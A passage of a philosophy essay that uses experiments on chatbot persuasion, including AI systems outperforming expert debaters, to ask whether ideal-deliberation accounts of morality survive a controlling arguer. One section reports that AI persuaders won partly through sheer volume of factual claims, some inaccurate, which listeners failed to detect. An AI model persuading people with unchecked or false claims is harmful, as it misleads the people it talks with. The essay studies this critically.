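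Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 in deontological inclination and *d* = 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, where *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random person who had talked with the deontological chatbot would have a higher deontological score than a random person from the other group about 74% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference between the groups. The corresponding figure for utilitarian scores is 76%. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, or about 65% and 70%. These are large effects for a single session, but the two groups still overlapped a good deal.

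Study 1 compared the two chatbots and had no group that talked with neither. Because the researchers assigned people at random, the gap between the groups is good evidence that it mattered which chatbot people talked with. But the change within each group is harder to interpret, because people might have answered differently the second time without any chatbot.

Lyu and colleagues take the persistence of the effect as evidence that people had internalised the arguments rather than just gone along with them. Politeness is indeed an unlikely explanation after two weeks. However, participants answered the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed with the chatbot, so someone who remembered deciding that a particular killing was justified could repeat that verdict without having adopted any general principle. New dilemmas at the last stage would have helped separate these possibilities.

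The researchers also suggest that the utilitarian change lasts longer than the deontological one, since only the deontological score fell significantly between the last two stages. This evidence is weak because the deontological score fell by 0.23 and the utilitarian score by 0.16, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

In the second study, Lyu and colleagues also tested whether the changes affected political opinions. They assigned 274 Americans to talk with one of the chatbots about the 20 dilemmas or, as a control, to judge them alone. Compared with the control group, people who talked with the deontological chatbot had higher deontological scores (*d* = 0.77) and, this time, lower utilitarian scores (*d* = −0.75). People who talked with the utilitarian chatbot had higher utilitarian scores (*d* = 0.67) and about the same deontological scores.

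All participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been set up to discuss, such as legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation, restrictions on gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the chatbots' effect on these ratings passed through changes in people's moral inclinations. They estimated that the rise in deontological inclination made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The rise in utilitarian inclination had no significant effect on any of them. These estimates are less secure than a direct comparison of groups, because the researchers had not assigned people's inclinations at random.

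The 11 policies come from both political sides, including abortion rights and gun restrictions as well as the death penalty and compulsory military service. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with stronger deontological inclinations prefer the status quo because they are wary of actively endorsing a change that might violate a moral value. Utilitarians, by contrast, can agree that results are what matter but disagree about what the results would be. So to settle Tomas's view of euthanasia, an adviser who converted him to utilitarianism would also have to influence what he expects to happen if it becomes legal.

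### Policy arguments and gifts to charity

The largest of these experiments mostly concern politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters and professional canvassers, using ten positions on British public policy. Many people's views on policy depend partly on moral judgments, but these positions were not moral dilemmas, and persuading someone that a policy would work need not change her values.

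People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. In the first two studies, AI systems raised agreement by 13.9 points more than the unrelated chat did. Members of the public raised it by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, had time to prepare, and could earn cash bonuses for success. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they raised agreement by 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement. The researchers also estimated the effectiveness of each human persuader, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points.

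Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also bad at detecting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether listeners felt their partner had made things up.

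This suggests that the controlling arguer would gain from having plenty to say, though it doesn't test her abilities directly, because she doesn't need falsehoods.

In a fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues studied charitable giving, which is closer to morality. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, with a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or with an AI about something unrelated. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with people who had the unrelated conversation, those who talked with Claude gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

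The donations were real but small, and they may not reflect a change in anyone's moral views. Someone who already thought she ought to help children abroad might only have learned that 50 pence would be useful.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among people who had discussed policy 5 to 10 months earlier and answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, participants received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. These intervals are much longer than the two weeks in the study of the deontological and utilitarian chatbots, whose effects might fade as much after several months, though nobody has checked.

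### How far this is from total control

The persuaders in these experiments fell far short of total control over which conclusions people would accept, how many people shifted their views and, where researchers measured it, how long the shift lasted.

The experiments mostly tested arguments for conclusions that many people already held. In the experiment by Tamura and colleagues, 65% of participants approved of diverting the trolley and 27% approved of pushing the man before they read the counterarguments, so at least a quarter already agreed with whichever side ChatGPT's text took. No experimenter tried to make people approve of cruelty for its own sake. The least popular conclusion in any of the experiments was probably that sibling incest is acceptable, and in the replications the strong argument for it did little or no better than the weak one.

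The persuaders also left many people unmoved. About two-thirds of readers kept their verdict after reading ChatGPT's counterargument, but they had no chance to reply to it, and doing so might have led some to change their minds later or made others more certain. In the policy experiments, 48% of those who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with an AI, a much higher share than human persuaders achieved but still slightly less than half. The chatbot in the study by Moore and colleagues always argued against its listeners' initial side, and it barely moved about half of them.

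Longer contact could make a persuader more powerful. Tomas's adviser has a month of evenings, but no experiment described here gave a persuader more than a few hours with anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. Repetition might keep a change of mind from fading, or each conversation might add less than the one before. It might also give the listener time to notice what the persuader is doing.

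Other features of the experiments probably make persuaders look stronger than they would be under ideal conditions. Except in the university course, people usually heard one side and had little or no chance to consult anyone else or look for objections. Some of the AI's factual claims were false. A careful theorist would not count most of these conversations as permitted paths of deliberation. They show how people respond to argument in practice, but they are only indirect evidence of what people would endorse after ideal reflection.

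However, the objection to ideal-deliberation accounts requires only a person who could end up on either side of a question, and several experiments moved the judgments of similar groups in opposite directions. The selfish and altruistic advice did this, as did the deontological and utilitarian chatbots. The researchers assigned people at random, so the groups probably didn't differ much to begin with.

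But a group can move in both directions even if none of its members can. Suppose half the participants could be persuaded only by utilitarian arguments and the other half only by deontological ones. The utilitarian chatbot would raise the average utilitarian score, and the deontological chatbot would raise the average deontological score, as in the experiment. Yet nobody would be like Tomas, because each person could move in only one direction, and an arguer could only choose whether to move her or leave her alone.

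Researchers could test this by persuading people of one view and then trying to persuade them of the opposite view, reversing the order for half of them. Even that test would be imperfect, because the first persuader would already have changed the person the second tried to persuade. Someone who resisted the second persuader might have agreed with him if she had heard him first. None of the experiments in this section ran such a test. Each participant heard the case for only one side of a question, or one counterargument to the view she already held.

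## Whether full information removes the power to steer

In most of the experiments, each participant heard only one side, so the persuaders could leave out whatever didn't suit them. A defender of an ideal-deliberation account can say that this is why they succeeded. The woman deciding about meat spent her month on either chicken sheds or herders, but ideal reflection would include both, along with everything else relevant to her question. An arguer who steers by selecting facts loses that power over a listener who has all of them.

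How much full information limits the arguer's power to steer depends on how the listener, S, comes to have the facts. If S had them all at once, S would meet them in no particular order, and the arguer couldn't stop the reflection early. If S has to acquire them, something has to determine the order, wording and pace.

### Brandt, Railton and Lewis on being informed

In what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly represents the relevant facts to himself, in an "ideally vivid way" and at an appropriate time. Despite its name, the process isn't a treatment. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt kept only the parts of real therapies that confront people with facts and logic. Brandt counted a desire as irrational if it would not survive this process, and as rational otherwise. Suppose a man hates the thought of city life because someone robbed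 him in a city when he was a boy. His aversion is irrational if it would fade once he had often and vividly considered how rare such robberies are.

Brandt also excluded the influence of prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Under these restrictions, Tomas's adviser couldn't call his refusal to kill squeamish or rely on his respect for her. But she could still choose how to make a fact vivid, when to raise it and how often to repeat it.

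Whether a desire passes Brandt's test can depend on how many times the information is repeated. A woman who reminds herself often enough that chocolate is only fat, sugar and cocoa may stop wanting it, but few people would say that her desire had been irrational. Brandt tried to keep his test realistic by counting a desire as irrational only to the extent that repetition "would actually diminish it". Piper objects, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, that this is no different from asking whether repetition could conceivably diminish it, since the therapy is hypothetical either way. A theorist has to say how long the imaginary therapy lasts, because a desire might survive fifty repetitions but not five thousand.

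Brandt accepted that a desire passes his test of rationality if the person learned it so firmly in childhood that no fact can weaken it. Sennett objects that this makes a compulsive eater's craving rational if knowing the dangers doesn't weaken it. Brandt's view also means that a school could protect a moral conviction from criticism by instilling it in Tomas at the age of six. His adviser couldn't argue him out of it, but only because the school had influenced him first.

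Railton described a state rather than a process, in which the adviser is an imagined version of the person who is fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning. Murphy (1999) notes two differences from Brandt's version. Brandt required only established facts, and Railton looks to what the informed self wants the actual self to want. For example, a man who has never studied mathematics may have an informed counterpart who loves it but sees that the man would be happier keeping bees, and so wants him to want that instead.

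An informed Tomas would presumably also know that the woman advising him had planned the month, and that the opposite order would have produced the opposite view. This might weaken his conviction, but it wouldn't determine which view he should adopt. Carlsmith makes a similar point about his imaginary novel that turns altruists into egoists. Even if a reader can predict exactly what she would think after finishing it, that doesn't settle whether she ought to think it.

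Lewis took ideal conditions to require the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with whatever a person is valuing. Someone wondering whether to value a monk's solitude has to imagine thoroughly what living in it would be like, and learning the monastery's timetable isn't enough for that. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains why this seems reasonable. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, but the desire he would have after tasting it is a better guide to his good because it responds to what pineapple is really like. Sobel and David Enoch have a separate dispute about whether a theorist who denies independent moral truths can use this reason for idealizing.

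### The same facts in different forms

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, argued that a procedure like Brandt's, in which a person vividly represents all the facts, doesn't settle what that person would end up wanting. People can represent the same facts in different ways, and the differences can affect their motivation.

Suppose a transplant would give each of the surgeon's five patients eleven more years. Tomas can think of this as a number, or he can picture a patient's daughter, now four, leaving school with her father watching. An arguer who must include every fact can describe the five with scenes like this and the sixth patient with a number. If the theorist requires her to describe everyone in the same form, she can still choose the form. A table of years gained and lost draws attention to the total, which favours the five, while a long portrait of each patient makes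 it harder to think of the sixth as a source of organs.

A defender can correctly reply that Tomas wasn't fully informed in this example when he had only the table, because the portrait contains more facts. But this doesn't answer Velleman, because a list of every fact in the portrait, written in the flat style of a police report, would probably still move Tomas less than the portrait does.

Another reply is to give Tomas every representation of each fact. The framing experiments offer some support for this, since hearing both descriptions seemed to help a little. But there is no complete set of representations, and Tomas would still meet them in some order and spend longer on some than on others. Choosing only the most vivid representation of each fact would not work either, because one extremely vivid fact can keep Tomas from thinking about the others.

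A realist can choose the representation that best helps Tomas notice what really matters about the case. On the constitutive reading, the theorist lacks that standard, just as she did when choosing a privileged path.

### Lives that one mind may not be able to compare

Lewis's kind of acquaintance raises a further problem when we must imagine a whole life. Rosati (1995) calls the informed self in accounts like those of Rawls, Brandt and Railton the "Ideal Advisor". This self knows what each of a person's possible lives would be like and prefers one or finds several tied for best, which seems to let it compare lives that have no common measure. It is unclear that one mind could take up all the perspectives this requires, because people value a life partly from within it, with traits and attachments that the life gave them.

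Sobel judged the full-information approach unworkable in 1994, though he later defended the reasons for idealizing. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, he asks how the informed self would learn what the possible lives are like. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reconstructs the argument as a series of choices. The informed self either lives the possible lives or only receives reports of them, in which case it may miss what a report can't convey. A deaf woman could know every physical fact about a string quartet and still not know how it sounds.

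If the informed self does live the lives, it could live them one after another and remember them all, but its memories would then change the later lives. A woman in a closed religious community may be contented partly because she has never imagined living any other way. Someone who arrives there with memories of twenty years as a jazz singer can't find out what that woman's life is like, because she already knows another way of living. The order of the lives would matter too, since a person who had been a nurse before he was a soldier would bring different expectations to the war than if he had been a soldier first.

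Alternatively, the informed self could forget each life before starting the next. It would then meet every life fresh, but it might judge the same life differently at different stages. If it praises the convent while living there and condemns it from the jazz club, the theorist needs a way to decide between the two judgments. The theorist could restore all the memories at the end, but whoever received them would need a character of her own to interpret them, and a cautious woman and a restless one might draw opposite conclusions. Murphy quotes Sobel on how a person's limitations shape what she can value. If Sobel is right, an informed self without those limitations may have lost some of her ability to appreciate the lives she is comparing.

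These arguments concern a person's own good, but they also apply to moral questions that depend on what other people's lives are like. To understand the surgeon case fully, Tomas would have to know how it feels to wait for a kidney, to be the healthy patient on the table, and to be the surgeon twenty years later. If he imagines waiting for the kidney first, the desperation he feels may affect how he imagines the other two experiences.

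Gwern collects several answers from defenders. Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life from true statements about it, without adopting its point of view. Beaulieu thinks a good enough memory would let one mind appreciate different perspectives. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs, with a points system to break ties. He accepts that the ranking will be rough, and points out that people can't rank ice creams perfectly either. Gwern similarly objects that Sobel's argument works only if the informed self must never make a mistake, which is more than we ask of any other judge.

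The appeal to rough accuracy is convincing if the informed self is estimating something. Campbell's ranking of ice creams can be nearly right because the person enjoyed one flavour more than another, regardless of the points assigned. On the constitutive reading, the informed self's preference makes one life better for the person, so there is no independent fact for it to approximate. The defender could say that close comparisons have no answer, and a commenter on Gwern's post proposes treating lives as incomparable when different informed selves recommend different ones. That is sensible for a choice between two good careers, but it is less helpful to Tomas because it could leave him with no answer about the killing.

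### How much a person could learn

Loeb (1995) agrees with much of Sobel's case and adds practical objections. Learning everything relevant to one person's good would take many lifetimes, and judgments about what is good would keep changing as new information arrived. Loeb argues that limiting the information to the science of the person's own day would make her good depend implausibly on when she lived.

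A limit of this kind would also let an arguer select the facts again. If the facts that count are the ones researchers have established, a sugar company can influence what is good for people by paying for some studies and not others, even if it misleads no one about the results. Murphy suggests that a more modest information requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. It might, but a theorist who requires less than all the facts has to say which ones matter, and an arguer would want to influence that decision.

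Loeb thinks we should reject full-information theories but traces their appeal to two intuitions. The first, about motivation, is roughly that something can't be good for a person if she wouldn't care about it however well she understood it. The second, about knowledge, is that people judge better when they know more. The two intuitions support different degrees of idealization. The more a person has to change to take in all the facts, the less reason she has to recognise the resulting desires as hers.

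Gwern answers that Loeb's practical problems arise for human beings but wouldn't arise for a sufficiently powerful mind. Loeb replies by appealing to the laws of psychology, but Gwern thinks these describe only one of the kinds of mind that physics allows. Even if Gwern is right, we still need to know how such a mind is relevant to Tomas.

Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by imagining a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. In its favourite world, patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines that compute something no human could understand. It admits that the machines probably aren't conscious, but says the result is a little like happiness. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he can see for himself, but the enhanced self tells him this would be a terrible mistake. On the constitutive reading, it is right if it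 is the correct idealization of Carlsmith, but he can't tell from his own reaction whether it has understood something wonderful or become a stranger to him.

He compares this with asking what a dog would want if it knew everything. We could perhaps imagine enlarging a dog's brain until it could hold all the facts, but we wouldn't ask the result whether to put down the original dog. The facts don't determine how to enlarge a mind, and different methods could produce selves with different values. Whoever designed the enlargement could therefore have more control than any adviser, even if the enlarged self knew everything, including the design.

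### When information is what changes the values

Some information might steer people as an arguer would, even though full information is supposed to reduce her power. In another of Carlsmith's cases, people who have spent time in bliss-producing machines regularly come to regard that time as the highest good. The machines give the brain a very strong reward signal of the same kind it gets from travel, good food or love. A woman who now cares more about friendship and achievement learns that she too would change her mind if she tried one.

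She can't be fully acquainted with the machine without going in. Afterwards, she might say that she had discovered how good such experiences are, and her friends might say that she had become an addict. On the tracking reading, one of these descriptions could be correct. On the constitutive reading, which one is correct depends on whether her ideal reflection includes the machine, and a theorist who insists on full acquaintance seems to have included it. An arguer who wanted to make people hedonists could do it without concealing anything, by insisting that they complete their information.

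The egoist novel has the same effect in print. If reflection has to take in every book that contains no falsehoods or logical errors, the altruist must read this one. Suppose it converts her to egoism whatever else she has read and in whatever order. She can then no longer end up an altruist, so an arguer can't choose which of the two views she reaches. Having fewer possible endpoints makes her harder to steer, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones deserve more trust.

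### Randomizing, repeating and forgetting

Several repairs keep the full-information requirement but try to neutralize the effect of how a person receives the facts. The most natural is to randomize their order. Sobel describes a test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the person cleanses their palate, comes equally hungry to each flavour, and tastes the flavours in varying orders. The test works because the lingering taste of toothpaste changes how the ice cream seems without changing which flavour the person prefers. It assumes that the person already has a preference, which the order of tasting can obscure but not change.

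If Tomas has such a preference about the surgeon, randomizing the order of the arguments could help reveal it. But in the small model, when his principles start out equal, the first argument creates the preference. Choosing the order by coin toss would take the choice away from the adviser, but it wouldn't make either outcome more truly Tomas's. Collecting his verdicts from many random orders would show how often he reaches each view, but this would run into the earlier difficulty about counting paths.

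Another repair is to have Tomas go through the material repeatedly until his view stops changing. This works only if later exposures can undo the effects of earlier ones, and in the small model they can't. The Tomas who starts level and hears the lifeboat argument first ends the first round with P at 9 and Q at 5. After he hears both arguments again, in either order, P is at 13 and Q is still at 5. The utilitarian principle's lead grows by 4 in each round, so repetition makes him more certain of the view that the adviser chose for him.

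Real people may not become entrenched in this way. A man who has read both arguments forty times may be able to see each from the other's side, or he may be bored and no longer feel the force of either. His view would be stable in both cases, so a theorist who relies on stability has to assume that repetition clarifies a reader's responses and doesn't just dull them.

Wiping Tomas's memory between exposures removes the effect of order, because he hears each argument from the same starting point. From the level start, the lifeboat argument alone takes him to P 8, Q 4, and the surgeon argument alone takes him to P 4, Q 8. Averaging the two results gives 6 for each principle, so he is still undecided. Any other answer requires a rule that gives one session more weight, and the adviser would want to choose that rule. Forgetting also interferes with reflective equilibrium, which depends on comparing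 cases. If Tomas can't remember the lifeboat, he can't notice that his verdict on it is hard to reconcile with his verdict on the surgeon.

### What the facts can settle

Full information prevents an arguer from steering people to many conclusions. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who takes his dog to the park to make it happy, without knowing that it is a simple robot that feels nothing. If Alfred learned the truth, nobody could use his concern for animals to persuade him to keep taking it there. The same applies to many political disagreements. Two people who care only about preventing suffering may disagree about legal euthanasia because they expect different results. An arguer can exploit that uncertainty, but not if both people know what effects the law would have.

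But Alfred's case is easy because he has one clear aim and a false belief about how to achieve it. Carlsmith suspects that idealization seems more powerful than it is because people have cases like this in mind. Theorists mostly want to use it in harder cases, to work out which of a person's conflicting values should give way.

On a Humean picture, a person can learn from facts how to get what he wants, but no fact by itself settles what he should want for its own sake. If the information Tomas has now doesn't entail how much saving five people should count against killing one, more information of the same kind won't either. Even if he knew how long each patient would live, that the killing would stay secret, and where his horror of it came from, he would still have to weigh the five against the one.

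New facts might still change how a deliberator weighs them, because facts can cause changes in attitude that they don't logically require. If the facts required one weighting, any competent reasoner who had them all would reach it, however they were presented. Since they don't, the weighting he reaches can depend on the form and order of the information even when none is missing. A realist, or a Kantian who thinks that reason itself favours one weighting, will reject this account.

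On the Humean picture, how much control the adviser keeps depends on what Tomas valued beforehand. If Tomas strongly favors one principle at the start, as in the small model, that already protects him against the ordering trick, and full information also stops the adviser from misleading him about what would happen. If he gives the principles equal weight at the start, he may know everything about the hospital and still reach a view that depends on which patient he imagined first.

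## Whether manipulation can be ruled out without assuming moral truths

The facts may not settle how Tomas should weigh five lives against one, so a theorist who doesn't want the adviser to settle it either will be inclined to ban her. Many ideal-deliberation accounts already have restrictions like this. Habermas requires a discussion free of coercion, Rawls requires a deliberator who is neither frightened nor upset, and Brandt forbids the use of prestige and evaluative language. These conditions are exclusion clauses, the parts of a definition of ideal reflection that rule out manipulation, distortion or undue influence. With a suitable clause, neither of the adviser's two months would be a permitted path, and the truth for Tomas would depend on what he would conclude without her.

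A realist can easily justify a clause that excludes manipulation, because manipulation tends to lead people away from the truth. On the constitutive reading, there is no moral truth for the adviser to lead Tomas away from until the theorist has said which paths of deliberation count. The theorist therefore needs another reason to exclude her, and must define manipulation without relying on which conclusions are correct.

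### Enoch's watch

Enoch (2005) argues in *Why idealize?* that this difficulty affects every kind of idealization, not just the exclusion of manipulators. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge her watch's battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and this reason would disappear. A theorist who holds that S's endorsement makes moral claims true seems to lose the same reason for wanting S to be rested and informed, since on that view there are no independent moral truths for S to detect.

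The adviser is like a magnet that slows a watch. If the time is whatever the watch shows, the magnet changes the time rather than making the watch wrong.

Enoch also considers the argument that accounts with ideal conditions match our moral judgments better than accounts based on what people actually want. He replies that this makes the conditions look like patches, which a theorist adds wherever the simple account gives an embarrassing answer. Sobel doubts that idealizers work this way, since hardly anyone can tell what a fully informed person would want, and so nobody could use full information to rig the result. This is a fair defence of full information but a weaker defence of an exclusion clause, because theorists usually think of adding the clause after they notice, and dislike, what a skilled arguer could make S endorse.

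Another possible reason is that we already treat people's calmer and better-informed judgments as more authoritative. Enoch accepts that we do, but thinks the best explanation is that we implicitly believe in values that are there to be discovered. He allows that theorists who openly revise ordinary moral thought may be able to justify their conditions by pointing to our practices.

### What the replies do about an arguer

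Sobel's reason for idealizing is that informed desires respond to what an option is really like. This relies on independent facts, but they are facts about the options, not about which option is best. Suppose a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would make her unhappy. She wants the marriage as she pictures it, which isn't available.

This gives a theorist grounds to exclude an arguer who misleads S about the options. If a developer's agent persuades villagers to sell their common by describing a tower block as a few cottages, they have endorsed a plan that doesn't exist, and we can discount their endorsement without assuming any moral truth. But Tomas understands the organ killing accurately at the end of both months. He knows who would die and who would find out, and each of his attitudes is toward the killing as it would actually be.

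Sobel's test of which ice cream a person likes best requires cleansing the palate between flavours. It is also double-blind, so nobody who runs it knows which answer would suit them. This excludes only people who would interfere with the tasting, not arguers in general. Suppose a server who loves pistachio adds sugar to each spoonful of it. We can object that the taster never tried plain pistachio. But if she instead spends a summer teaching him to notice and enjoy its bitterness, he tastes it accurately and prefers it. He cleanses his palate so that he can taste each flavour accurately, and that gives us no reason to exclude her.

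Sobel's argument concerns a person's own good, though he thinks it extends to reasons for action. Enoch replies in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the challenge stands. He points out that theorists who build moral facts out of people's responses usually privilege some responses over others. His complaint is especially hard to answer when the theorist privileges the responses S has without an adviser over those S has with one, because S may understand the options equally well in both cases.

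Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, defends idealization without appealing to independent truths about reasons. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to act if she would be disposed to act on it when rational. He offers two replies to Enoch. One is that people ordinarily think of reasons as independent of them but should revise this view, as many philosophers think we should revise our view of colour because of the science of vision. Lettuce may seem green in itself, but perhaps it is green only because of how it looks to ordinary perceivers in normal light. The other is that ordinary moral thought is not committed to independent truths, since surveys of people's opinions on the matter don't clearly show that it is.

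In either case, Jurjako argues, idealization is justified by the need to distinguish reasons people have from reasons they only seem to have. He uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone who wants a gin and tonic is handed a glass of petrol without knowing it. She mistakenly thinks she has a reason to drink it.

The need to allow for error is a reason to have some ideal conditions, but it doesn't determine which ones. Suppose the ideal conditions for Tomas included a month with the adviser that began with the lifeboat. If he thinks today that the surgeon may not kill, a theorist could say he is mistaken, because he would think otherwise after the month. So an account that includes the adviser can allow for error as easily as one that excludes her.

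The comparison with colour is more promising, because we can exclude red lamps when we say that lettuce is green without needing a truth about lettuce that is independent of perceivers. But red lamps are unusual, and it is convenient to agree on daylight, whereas persuasion is a normal part of moral thought. People reflect on moral questions among parents, priests, newspapers and opinionated friends, and a Tomas whom nobody had ever tried to persuade would be stranger than one with an adviser. A theorist could still stipulate that moral reflection must take place away from persuaders, but that would be a convention, and what the surgeon may do matters much more to Tomas than which light we treat as standard for lettuce. Attila Tanyi, one of the critics to whom Jurjako replies, makes the related point that we lose little by revising our view of colour, but reasons might lose their authority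 over us if we revised our view of them in the same way. Jurjako accepts that this could happen but doesn't think it has to.

### Whatever it takes

A theorist might try to avoid all this by defining the ideal conditions as the ones in which S judges correctly. Crispin Wright and Mark Johnston both warned against this in discussing claims of the form "a thing is F if and only if suitable people would judge it to be F in suitable conditions". If suitable conditions are whatever it takes to get the answer right, every claim of this form is true. For example, there is an even number of stars if and only if S would believe so in conditions that made S right about the number of stars. This is true, but it doesn't explain what makes the number even.

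Wright therefore required a theorist to describe the conditions in substantial terms. He also required that whether the conditions hold not depend on the facts the account is supposed to explain.

An exclusion clause can break these rules without containing the words "whatever it takes". Suppose it bans undue influence, defined as influence that leads S to give a consideration more weight than it deserves. To apply the clause to Tomas, we would have to know how much weight the five patients deserve, which is what he was trying to work out. If the clause bans distortion, we need to know what his undistorted view would be. Banning "manipulation" has the same problem if the word just means wrongful influence, because the theorist then needs an account of which influences are wrongful.

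A clause against manipulation can sometimes use a moral word without making the account circular. Suppose a theorist wants to explain only what justice requires, and defines manipulation as changing a person's mind in a way that disrespects him. This definition assumes some truth about respect, but it doesn't assume an answer about justice. On Southwood's reading, Rawls's account is similar, because its demand for impartiality comes from outside the choice it governs.

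A theorist who wants to explain every moral truth by ideal endorsement can't take a truth about respect for granted. She would have to say that the adviser's method is disrespectful, for Tomas, because he would judge it disrespectful after ideal reflection. But whether the adviser may take part in that reflection depends on whether her method is disrespectful. If the adviser takes part, she may convince Tomas that expert persuasion is a compliment to his intelligence.

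Jurjako faces a version of this problem. Voin Milevski objects that if correct judgments about reasons are just those that a rational person would endorse in ideal conditions, there may be nothing independent to distinguish correct judgments from incorrect ones. Jurjako replies that his account concerns what reasons are, not how we find out about them. The reply succeeds only if "rational" doesn't already mean "responsive to the right reasons". Jurjako avoids that by using a thin notion of rationality, which mostly means avoiding self-defeating patterns of action, thought and desire. He adds that people can refine the notion in light of their experience and relations with one another.

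So his account has some content, but its notion of rationality is too thin to exclude the adviser, because Tomas isn't defeating his own aims at the end of either month. A richer notion, on which a rational person isn't unduly impressed by whichever case comes first, might exclude the adviser, but then someone has to say how much influence is undue. And if people may refine the notion by talking with each other, an arguer can take part and influence how they refine it.

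### Tests that use no moral words

To avoid assuming moral truths, a theorist needs to identify manipulation by features that people could recognise without already having moral views. A proposed test can fail by letting in influence that seems manipulative or by shutting out influence that seems harmless. It is easy to exaggerate the harm of shutting out too much, because excluding a path to a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion false. S loses nothing if S would reach the same conclusion another way. The loss is real when the excluded influence was the only thing that would have made S notice something.

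The simplest test is whether the arguer says anything false. It allows Tomas's adviser and Carlsmith's egoist novel, and it excludes some influence that seems harmless. Suppose a father stops hitting his son after reading a newspaper report that exaggerates a study's findings. The report made him watch the boy's face, and he saw how frightened his son was. If he learned that the numbers were wrong, he would still think he should stop. A better version of the test would exclude only conclusions S would give up on learning the truth. Sobel's argument supports that version, since a conclusion that depends on a false belief isn't about the world as it is. But the revised test still allows the adviser.

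Another possible test is whether the influence bypasses S's reasoning, as hypnosis and a blow to the head do. The adviser passes this test too, because Tomas reasoned the whole time. Much moral learning also doesn't go through reasoning. A man may become more patient with the old after months of washing his dying mother, without having considered any argument. A woman whose depression has left her indifferent to her children may care about them again once she takes a drug. If we exclude every influence that doesn't give people reasons, we exclude the drug, even though it may be the only thing that would have worked.

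The theorist could reply that the drug restores her ability to respond to reasons, whereas hypnosis interferes with it. That is plausible, but it assumes her children give her reasons to care about them. If a drug made her indifferent to strangers, its maker could equally say it had cured her of a delusion.

The double-blind condition suggests testing the influencer instead, and excluding anyone who wants S to reach a particular conclusion. This would exclude the adviser in both months, but it would also exclude almost everyone who has ever campaigned for a moral cause. Someone who grew up among slave owners might never have questioned slavery if an abolitionist hadn't wanted to change his mind. The test would also allow the same sequence of cases if Tomas came across it by accident, or if a school's timetable produced it without anyone intending a result, even though the order of the cases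 would still have made him a utilitarian.

Carlsmith considers another possibility, which he credits to a discussion with Nick Beckstead. We could find out which ways of reasoning give correct results in subjects that have them, such as physics and statistics, and use those ways of reasoning in ethics. Applied to arguers, this would exclude any method of persuasion that leads people astray about matters that can be checked. It would exclude an orator who could convince an audience that two and two make five. It might also exclude anyone who relied on the order of presentation, if the same trick made people misjudge, say, which of two medicines works better.

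This test at least has a clear subject, and people could run it. But Carlsmith asks why standards that science uses because they are accurate should govern morality, where, on the constitutive reading, there is nothing to be accurate about. The test also counts against some good influences. Spending a week beside a patient in uncontrollable pain is a bad way to estimate how many patients suffer like that, because one vivid case crowds out the statistics, but it may be the only way for a legislator to understand what he is voting on. The test would also approve a demand for consistency, which works very well in mathematics, even though the adviser exploited that demand in Tomas's case.

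### Persuasion that would have worked for anything

The test that comes closest to describing a controlling arguer is whether a piece of persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If so, that counts against it. Carlsmith, who says the test emerged from discussion with the researcher Carl Shulman, gives the examples of a fiery orator called Bob and a complex pattern of pixels, either of which could convince you of anything.

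Carlsmith himself describes counterexamples in both directions. People become attached to the town where they grew up, and they would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there. The same is partly true of their love for their families. If we excluded every influence of this kind, we would remove much of what a person brings to reflection. In the other direction, the egoist novel passes the test because its effect depends on its content. We couldn't expect the same rate of conversion if we replaced its egoism with a case for vegetarianism. Any other idea that takes people over because of its particular content would also pass.

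It is also unclear what we should hold fixed when we ask whether the persuasion would have worked with different content. Each of the adviser's arguments passes the test on its own, since the lifeboat case favours helping the greater number and can't be used to favour individual claims. Her month of persuasion as a whole fails, because with the same skill over the same evenings she could have produced the opposite view. But if we describe the persuasion broadly enough, even honest teaching fails, because a class that follows good arguments wherever they lead would have accepted any conclusion for which the teacher had good arguments.

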